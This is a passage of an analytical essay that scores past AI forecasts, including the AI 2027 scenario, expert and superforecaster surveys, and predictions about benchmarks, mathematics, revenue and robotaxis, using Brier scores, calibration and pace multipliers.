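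The tasks also weren't independent. Five of the six surprises that worsened the score involved language or code: transcribing speech, writing Python, explaining game moves and answering two kinds of difficult question. A forecaster who failed to anticipate large language models would have got most of these wrong. The 32 tasks therefore provide much less evidence than 32 independent tests would, and a different mix, with more robotics and fewer questions about text, could have given a very different score.

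### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A judge checks it by grouping predictions by probability and counting how many in each group came true.

| Rounded forecast | Average forecast with straight lines | Tasks | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| 50% | 59% | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 (100%) |

With the rounded figures, researchers seem too cautious about the tasks they thought unlikely. Much of that apparent caution disappears with straight-line estimates, which put the average forecast for those tasks at about 17%. That implies four successes, and there were six. A difference of one or two tasks could easily be luck. The calibration looks good, but the top group has only one task, so the survey provides almost no evidence of how often AI researchers are right when they are 90% sure.

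A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Because 10 of the 32 tasks happened, someone who gave every task a 31% chance would have been perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts wouldn't have helped anyone decide which tasks to prepare for. The Brier score and the calibration table are therefore more useful together.

It's easier to check calibration if the forecaster plans for it. *Hurtling through 2026* describes forecasts in five areas, including video and mathematics. For each area, the forecaster named a task they thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one they gave about a 20% chance. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should happen, and the expected Brier score is 0.16. With only five tasks in each group, though, three or five successes among the easier ones would also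 be consistent with good calibration.

### The "false" verdicts in 2026

Levermore's verdicts apply to early 2023, so later events don't make them wrong. Those events do show how the same forecasts fared over a longer period.

| Task judged "false" in 2023 | Researchers gave even odds by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school essay that gets high marks | 2023 | Done |
| Doing as well as the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2051 | Done |
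| Producing and proving theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | Proving done, producing arguable |
| Beating people at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | Probably feasible, no well-known demonstration |

The essay verdict was doubtful even at the time. Levermore accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot was good enough but did not change the verdict because the chatbot came out slightly too late, even though OpenAI must have built the underlying model earlier. The survey asked about feasibility, so "true" was probably the better answer. That answer would have raised the score from 0.21 to about 0.24.

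The Putnam is a very hard mathematics contest for North American university students. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems. The best student had scored 90. The model and the students weren't tested under equal conditions, because the problems were already public, but the perfect Olympiad scores of July 2026 make it hard to doubt the ability.

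The theorem task raises the same difficulty as Simon and Newell's theorem prediction, because it asks AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them. *Hurtling through 2026* forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Its author first decided that the wave of AI proofs had clearly refuted this, then looked more closely and found the result more ambiguous. For the 2016 survey, it seems fair to say that AI has met the proving part of the milestone and that the rest is unclear. Even so, a large part of the milestone arrived about forty years before the date by which researchers gave it a 50% chance.

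Scoring the survey again at its ten-year point would therefore add two errors of over 0.8, if the theorem task counts as done. The forecasts might look better on the 15 tasks for which the median researcher gave even odds at exactly ten years. Levermore had already counted six of those as done by 2023, and one or two more, such as reading a text aloud as well as a professional, would bring the total to the seven or eight that the forecasts implied.

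### Pace multipliers

Hit rates and Brier scores both count a near miss in time as a failure. A pace multiplier instead divides the speed of actual progress by the speed a forecast implied. A value of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast as forecast. Todd (2026) used the idea informally in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, suggesting that what AI company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months, a multiplier between one-third and 1.

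The best-known use of the method is on *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. It describes in detail how a fictional company could automate coding and then reach superintelligence in 2027, and includes many figures that anyone could later check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both co-wrote the scenario, graded its figures for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded that measurable progress had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

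One forecast was about SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks in Python. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The simplest multiplier compares the gains:

(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 ≈ 0.19

Progress was therefore about a fifth of what the scenario predicted. The result is closer to the prediction if progress is measured through the end of 2025, when the best score was 81%, a gain of nine points in about nine months. If "mid-2025" means the end of August, the scenario had predicted a gain of 13 points in five months, so the multiplier becomes 0.38.

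A judge can also compare times instead of gains, by checking when the scenario reached the current real level. Lifland and Kokotajlo seem to have used this method, at least for company valuations. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out and $500 billion in October 2025, while companies in the scenario reached $500 billion in June. Depending on the exact days, the real rise took two to three and a half times as long, which gives a multiplier of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Lifland later put the figure at 0.44. The two methods agree when growth follows a straight line, but they can differ considerably when the curve gets steeper.

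Valuations are awkward to measure either way because they jump when a company raises money and stay flat in between. A few months after the grading, Lifland thought valuations were roughly back on schedule.

### Which score counts

In October 2025 *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded from the same SWE-bench forecast that the scenario was late by "weeks, not months". It counted scores from models that make many attempts at a problem in parallel and submit the most promising one. By that measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 80% in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% at the end of September.

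A commenter pointed out that the starting score must then change too. An earlier Claude model had already reached 70.3% with parallel attempts when the scenario appeared. The forecast therefore implied a rise of about 15 points in five months, or three points a month. The actual rise was about 12 points in six months, or two points a month. That gives a multiplier of about 0.67, more than three times the figure for single attempts. Both sides had the numbers right, and stating in the forecast whether the score was for one attempt or many would have prevented the dispute.

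OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, posed a similar problem. The scenario predicted a score of 65%, but by the autumn developers were reporting results on a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored higher on the new version than on the old one, while OpenAI's Operator scored lower, so scores cannot be converted simply from one version to the other. The commenter estimated that progress on the original version was about 46% slower than forecast, while the post counted 62% on the new version as nearly a success.

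CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that developers have been moving from SWE-bench Verified to the harder SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages, because models are approaching the older benchmark's ceiling. Near that ceiling, a low multiplier may only mean that there is little left to gain.

### From 58% to 84% with the same grades

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 individual predictions. The mean grade was 75% and the median was 84%. They preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%.

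The gap arises because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Suppose those seven all scored 100% and the other eight, spread over four categories, all scored 50%. The 15 predictions would average 73%, but the five categories would average 60%. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose to average the categories because they think the main uncertainty is what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, not how much companies will buy. Their reasoning seems right, and their choice gave their own scenario the lower grade.

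The speed that a forecast implied can also be uncertain. METR's time horizon for 80% success was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the statistical model behind the scenario. But the team's original graph contained an error and showed a much faster rise, and the time horizon was growing at only 0.66 times that pace. The 1.04 figure is appropriate for testing the model, and 0.66 for judging whether readers got an accurate picture in April 2025.

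The worst grade was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. The grading put it at only 17% of the predicted pace, largely because the team had changed its mind about the starting point. The team wrote the scenario before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. It later decided that uplift in early 2025 had been lower than it first estimated, and that uplift had only reached about that original estimate by the end of the year. Measured from the original estimate, uplift had hardly increased, even though it had risen during the year. In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project said that this "arguably" made the grade unfairly harsh. A judge could report the error in the starting point separately from the rate of growth.

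### Revising the grade

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that newer data put the pace at about 75%. A month later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the metrics and averaging method.

Going by these figures, AI seems to have been catching up with the scenario, but some of the change comes from the method. The new assessment dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench one, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also left out the largest Chinese company's computing budget, for lack of data. Removing old forecasts makes sense if the aim is to measure the current pace, but it means that the rise from 65% to 75% is not a direct measure of acceleration. A fair comparison would apply the new method to the February data as well.

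Someone in Hamburg with no connection to the scenario's authors ran a tracker that graded the scenario by counting claims. In 2026 the tracker listed 53.

| Status | Claims |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's author reported that 27 of the 53 claims (51%) were confirmed, ahead or on track. The share rises to 61% without the nine that nobody could test yet, and to 87% without the "emerging" ones as well. None of these figures conflicts with a pace of 65%, because a count of claims doesn't measure speed. Many of the claims were easier to get right than the benchmark forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that their description of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it.

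The tracker's author found a difference that an average hides: predictions about security and government were often ahead of schedule, while those about capabilities were mostly behind. For example, the scenario had an AI system with exceptional hacking skills in early 2027, but Anthropic reported about a year earlier that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

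### Using the multiplier to predict

Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the multiplier to adjust the scenario's forecasts. In the scenario, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those times become 21/0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33/0.65 ≈ 51 months, or roughly December 2027 to July 2029. They then moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expected the growth of computing power and staff to slow.

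A multiplier below 1 did not necessarily mean that the authors had been too optimistic. In a note they added to the scenario in November 2025, they explained that 2027 was their single most likely year, but their medians were later. The scenario had a "superhuman coder" arriving in March 2027, while Lifland's median was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project. Counting from April 2025, arrival in mid-2030 would be a multiplier of about 0.37, so a pace of 65% was faster than Lifland had expected.

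A reader of *Checking in on AI-2027* explained why a story built from the most likely next steps tends to predict events too early. If each of five steps will most likely take a month, none can finish more than a month early, but any could take six months longer, so the total will probably be more than five months. Lifland replied that the authors had not built the scenario purely in this way, but the effect is a good reason to compare reality with a forecaster's median as well as with the published story.

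Dividing dates by a multiplier also assumes that the pace will stay constant. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI, to calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This put the AI speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even under their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so the AI speed-up could still turn out to be behind the scenario.

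## What the scorecards show about near-term forecasts

The grades for *AI 2027* apply to one scenario by a small team. Many researchers, professional forecasters and members of the public have also made numerical predictions about AI progress in 2025 and 2026, and enough of the deadlines have passed to compare their accuracy.

### Enthusiasts' forecasts for 2025

AI Digest (2025), a website that tracks AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, recruited mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, describes the group as fairly junior, with strong views. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would turn out extremely badly. Such a group would be more likely than most to believe hype about AI.

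| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Ordinary computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with known answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

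On RE-Bench, the code the AI starts with scores 0 and a human expert's solution scores 1. The median forecast was very close on two benchmarks, too high on one and clearly too low on two.

The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast owed more to luck than it appears. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The combined forecast happened to be 40%.

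Forecasters did worst on Cybench. Some thought companies would keep quiet about a high score, because it would suggest that their models could help hackers. The forecasters also had an outdated starting point, because AI Digest didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured a score of 45%.

More than a third of respondents added a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Across the five benchmarks and two questions about revenue and public opinion, an average of 77% of these ranges contained the answer, which is good calibration, but only 58% did on revenue.

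The revenue question covered the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. AI Digest had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the higher starting figure, so the old figure explains roughly 40% of the miss. The rest is because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, which hardly anyone expected.

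The same forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's polls, but about 0.6% did. The question measures priorities rather than worry, since someone can be quite anxious about AI and still name the cost of living.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three increases as having happened. A fourth question, about persuasion, became void when OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

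The verdict on the weapons question is debatable. That spring, AI Digest wrote that it would not be able to resolve this question either, because OpenAI had started to track the risk differently. If the question counts as a yes, the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26 on the three questions, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. If the question is void, the score on the other two is 0.14, which is good.

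Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made mistakes similar to the group's. She reports on Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and that her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low. Her median forecasts for the end of 2026 were a METR time horizon of 24 hours, a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and annualised revenue of $110 billion. By November, the time horizon had reached 27 hours, though measured on new tasks, and the index had reached 174. Revenue had already passed $100 billion in July, so all three forecasts will probably turn out too low.

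### Superforecasters, experts and the public

The people who took AI Digest's survey were self-selected. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, picks its participants more carefully. It relies heavily on superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts. Most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence services.

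In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. Four of the 38 were about AI benchmarks and contests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

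| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by much more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvement in language models drove all four, so the experts' real advantage is a good deal smaller.

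Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts may expect more from the technologies they work on, which would explain why their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

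Members of the public did far worse than superforecasters or experts. But the typical superforecaster or expert failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

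The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), runs a monthly survey. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts thought it would reach 90% by then. According to Todd, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd, who had also joined the panel, predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030.

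Todd blames part of this error on thinking about benchmark scores in percentage points. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, so steady improvement looks slow at first, then very fast, then slow again. Converting a score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), corrects for this. On this scale, the rise from 2% to 40% is 3.5 units and took about a year, while the rise from 40% to 94% is 3.2 units and took about nine months. Someone who had extended the log-odds trend would have underestimated the speed of the second rise only slightly.

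Panellists also had trouble keeping up with AI progress over much shorter periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which respondents forecast the longest METR time horizon, at 80% success, by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

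Most panellists also underestimated how much work AI would assist with by the end of 2025, but they overestimated how fast that share would grow. Todd notes that most expected 4%, when the actual figure was 5.7%. As Murphy and colleagues explain, the panel had been working from an estimate of 2% for 2024, which the economists behind it later revised to 4.1%. The panellists had therefore predicted that AI use would double in about a year, when it actually grew by about 40%.

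The panel's most quoted result, that experts see a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, also needs careful reading. As a reader points out in a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, panellists were asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid". Some panellists probably did answer with their own probabilities, though.

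### The Millennium Prize question

In the summer of 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. Six of the seven problems were open at the time. The median expert gave 10% for 2027, about 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, but individual experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

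AI then solved two of the problems within three months. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026, and Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The answer for 2027 will probably be no, even though it seems obvious that it should be yes.

The resolution criteria require credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that AI or people with substantial help from AI have found a solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel's research, says he looked up the Clay Institute's rules. The institute won't consider a prize until at least two years after publication, so a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. Mayland gave a probability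 of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

If the answer for 2027 is no, Mayland's Brier score will be 0.0004, which is almost perfect. Todd gave a 7% chance by the same date and now calls that forecast "woefully off", but under the panel's rules it will probably score about 0.005, which is also excellent. Someone who had correctly foreseen the events of 2026 and given 90%, without reading the Clay Institute's rules, would score 0.81.

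The institute that runs LEAP could still decide otherwise. The question refers to reports that someone has found a solution and does not mention a prize, so a statement from the Clay Institute in 2027 that the Navier–Stokes proof is correct might be enough. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he "was thrilled that the problem was solved", but he was speaking for himself.

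If the Clay Institute credits people with either proof, LEAP will ask five mathematicians whether AI's contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". The last condition would be the difficult one for Navier–Stokes, because Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had supplied the strategy and might eventually have finished the proof themselves.

The answer for 2030 is also uncertain because the Clay Institute may take much longer than two years. In the only previous case, the Poincaré conjecture, the institute's announcement came seven years after publication.

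Most of the panellists probably gave low probabilities because they didn't expect AI to solve the problems, rather than because they had read the Clay Institute's rules. Few members of the public would have looked up those rules, yet the public gave much the same answers as the experts. The rules also have much less effect on the 2030 forecast, which was still only about 20%.

AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, repeated in December 2024 with over 1,000 participants, supports that reading without this complication. According to Todd, the median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. AI Impacts asks when tasks will become feasible, so the Clay Institute's approval is irrelevant. The estimate was about 28 years too late. Probably only a few hundred people or fewer answered this question, because AI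 Impacts gives most questions to a random fraction of respondents, but sampling error could not plausibly account for 28 years.

Metaculus had two related questions. In November 2025, forecasters on the first, by the user isinlor (2020), gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem. The second, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires a peer-reviewed publication and an AI that works on its own.

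| Forecast | Made in | Probability or date | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, median researcher | December 2024 | Even odds by about 2054 | AI could do it |
| LEAP, median expert | Mid-2025 | 10% by 2027, 60% by 2040 | The Clay Institute reports a solution |
| isinlor's question | November 2025 | 38% | AI solves the next problem, whenever that is |
| Metaculus, 17 forecasters | June 2026 | Even odds by December 2035 | AI works independently and a journal publishes the proof |

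Both 2026 proofs clearly meet the condition in the first row. Neither yet meets the condition in the last row, and perhaps neither will, because OpenAI's researchers moved agents and ideas between groups and Alpöge guided Claude's search. Depending on the condition used, one could therefore cite the 2035 forecast as a serious underestimate or as unrefuted.

A few people anticipated AI's progress in mathematics. In early 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and press reports later suggested he meant Navier–Stokes. His timing was off by only a few months, though a different company solved the problem. Mayland considered this remark the most important evidence and was surprised that other panellists had not given it more weight. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made a bold prediction about AI and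 mathematics in July 2025. Todd counts him among the few who anticipated the progress, and recalls that Gary Marcus dismissed the prediction as "pure fantasy".

### Overhyped or underestimated?

Todd reviewed these and other forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had done somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were the only group that had generally been too optimistic, by a small margin.

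AI Forecast Ledger, with its one hit in five, gives the opposite impression. Its four misses are the forecasts that:

- deep learning would outperform radiologists by 2021 (Hinton);
- AI would write 90% of code by late 2025 (Amodei);
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk);
- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI).

Two scorecards can reach opposite conclusions and both be right, because they can cover different people's forecasts. Suppose a hundred people predict when AI will reach some milestone. The earliest prediction is 2025, the median is 2040, and AI reaches the milestone in 2027. Someone who checks the median will find that it was 13 years too late, while someone who collects the boldest claims will record the 2025 prediction as a failure, even though it was off by only two years.

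Some of the predictions the Ledger counts as misses may also have come true only a little late, as Amodei's perhaps did. Whether Altman's prediction came true depends on what it means for an agent to join the workforce, since companies were already paying for coding agents in 2025. Musk's prediction still hasn't clearly come true a year after its deadline.

Todd's rule of thumb, that "six months" from a company leader means six to 18 months, fits Amodei's forecast well. But the rule allows a prediction to take three times as long as stated, or thirty years for a ten-year prediction, so it would excuse some fairly bad forecasts.

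"Almost everyone" is also a bit too strong. The people who answered AI Digest's survey were about right on benchmarks, and Cotra was slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic, as its scenario was ahead of reality on most measures. None of these forecasters ran an AI company, but many already expected very rapid progress. Todd's finding holds up much better for superforecasters, the public and AI researchers more broadly.

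Other collections have no category for forecasts that come true. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), for example, files every forecast as either "falsified" or "open". It also includes the quotation from *Life* magazine that Minsky denied. Even if all its other entries are accurate, a list like this is useless for estimating how often AI forecasts fail.

Sceptics do just as badly when judged by the same method. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been*, Luu checked the claims of Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic he had come across. In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026, while that of Google's parent company rose by 15% and then 23%. These figures refute the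 claim that the companies couldn't grow, but not the better sceptical argument that their spending on AI won't pay off.

The fairest test would use every forecast a group made on a fixed list of questions chosen before anyone knew the answers. AI Digest's survey and the Forecasting Research Institute's studies come closest. They support Todd on what AI can do, but their results on AI's effects are more mixed.

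### Capability, money, jobs and robots

Three of the Ledger's four misses were about people's work. Forecasters in general have found it much harder to predict how AI will change work and the physical world than how it will score on tests, but their errors don't all go in the same direction.

Revenue has beaten nearly every forecast. Superforecasters on LEAP expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Revenue is a measure of adoption, so forecasters don't always underestimate capability and overestimate adoption.

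Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. People who predicted rapid job losses, such as Hinton in his remark about radiologists, did worse. AI revenue can rise so fast without such effects because a company can buy AI tools for its programmers without laying any of them off. LEAP has asked how the number of jobs will change in 16 occupations, from software developers to waiters, but the first of those forecasts won't resolve until January 2028.

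Progress on physical machines has been even slower. Brooks's predictions that useful household robots would take a long time have so far done well. The best recent forecasts for comparison are LEAP's on driverless taxis. The Forecasting Research Institute gave panellists its own estimate that driverless taxis provided about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024.

| Forecaster | 2027 | 2030 | Implied growth to 2027 |
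|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 7.3% | 20% | Triples every year |
| Mayland | 2.2% | 17.3% | Doubles every year |

Mayland started from the growth rate at the time and then considered what might change it. Companies have to build cars and win approval city by city, and one bad accident could stop growth for a year, which matters a lot when the share is doubling annually. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that AI's abilities are like a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly into the real world. Nobody can score either forecast yet. Mayland's differs only slightly from the experts' for 2030 but much more for 2027, so they mostly disagree about how soon driverless taxis will spread.

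The institute's 2022 tournament shows a similar pattern beyond AI. Forecasters expected language models to progress more slowly than they did, and expected faster progress in hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. These machines captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. Unlike a new language model, which anyone can use the day it is released, an industrial plant needs a site, permits and years of construction.

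### Two long forecasts of the near future

Some forecasters have described several years of AI progress in a single account. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", an essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The table shows how eight of the essay's main predictions stood after two years.

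| Prediction | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates in knowledge work by 2025–26 | On track |
| Computing power and better algorithms each contribute about a threefold gain per year | On track |
| Spending accelerates towards trillions of dollars | On track, ahead of the essay |
| Freely available models fade and secret methods protect the US lead | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Open |
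| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027–28 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion in 2027–29 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives someone a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

The quantitative predictions did best and were also the easiest to judge. The essay's failed prediction was a more political claim that whoever kept the best algorithms and models secret would gain a lasting advantage. Chinese companies instead released models only about three to six months behind the best American ones. In the essay's defense, the very best models have stayed secret, but a lead of a few months is a weak basis for a lasting advantage. "Wrong" therefore seems a fair verdict on the prediction as most readers would have understood it.

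The verdict on the essay's revenue forecast changed within months. The essay sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year, and estimates from spring 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic together at roughly half that. By July, their combined annual rate had passed $100 billion. The forecast then looked accurate if it meant the industry's revenue, but still too optimistic if it meant a single company's.

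Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a similar story in August 2021. "What 2026 Looks Like" went year by year from 2022 and is well regarded by people who have looked back at it. It described excitement about chatbots before ChatGPT existed, and predicted that AI assistants able to act for their users would arrive in 2026, which was very close. It predicted that AI would match human experts at the negotiation game *Diplomacy* in 2025. That was probably too late, because in 2022 Meta's Cicero program ranked in the top tenth of people who had played more than one game in an online league. Kokotajlo also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories, which has happened much less than he described.

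As in the surveys, the technology arrived on time or early, and the social effects were harder to predict. The story is better evidence of Kokotajlo's skill than of how predictable AI was, because many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and readers mostly went back to the account that had turned out well. *AI 2027* is a useful second test because Kokotajlo published it before the outcome was known. Events have moved more slowly than that scenario described, which suggests that he is a good forecaster but not an uncanny one.

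### From next year to the rest of the century

The Forecasting Research Institute compared how accurate participants in its 2022 tournament had been on short-term questions with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate participants were about as worried about AI as the least accurate. Short-term accuracy therefore doesn't help much in deciding whose forecasts for 2050 or 2100 to trust.

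This result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Many of the 38 questions were about rare events or slow trends, so someone could do well on them just by assuming little would change. Many also had nothing to do with AI. The tournament therefore can't show whose long-term forecasts to believe, though a longer record might.

In AI Digest's survey, which allows a more direct comparison, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. As Epoch AI points out, someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think that HLMI is far off, because they doubt that high scores will translate into the ability to do whole jobs. It contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is several decades away.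 They differ less about next year's scores than about what the scores mean, so those scores won't settle their disagreement.

Forecasters who repeatedly err in one direction still have reason to adjust. If AI reaches a level four years before a forecaster expected it, that forecaster should probably bring some later dates forward too. LEAP's members did this to some extent between mid-2025 and spring 2026, when they raised their estimates of how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Superforecasters, who had been among those predicting the slowest near-term progress, raised their estimates about twice as much as the experts did, while the public hardly changed theirs.

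In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. The institute defined AGI roughly as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. It counted AGI as having arrived once most LEAP members agreed that it had.

Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that assumption, experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying each by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 40% and 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065, later than the headline suggests.

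The panel made these forecasts before the proofs of September and November 2026, and its members may since have moved their dates again. How far they should move them depends on whether success in mathematics carries over to work whose answers are harder to check. The institute's next large batch of tournament questions falls due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.
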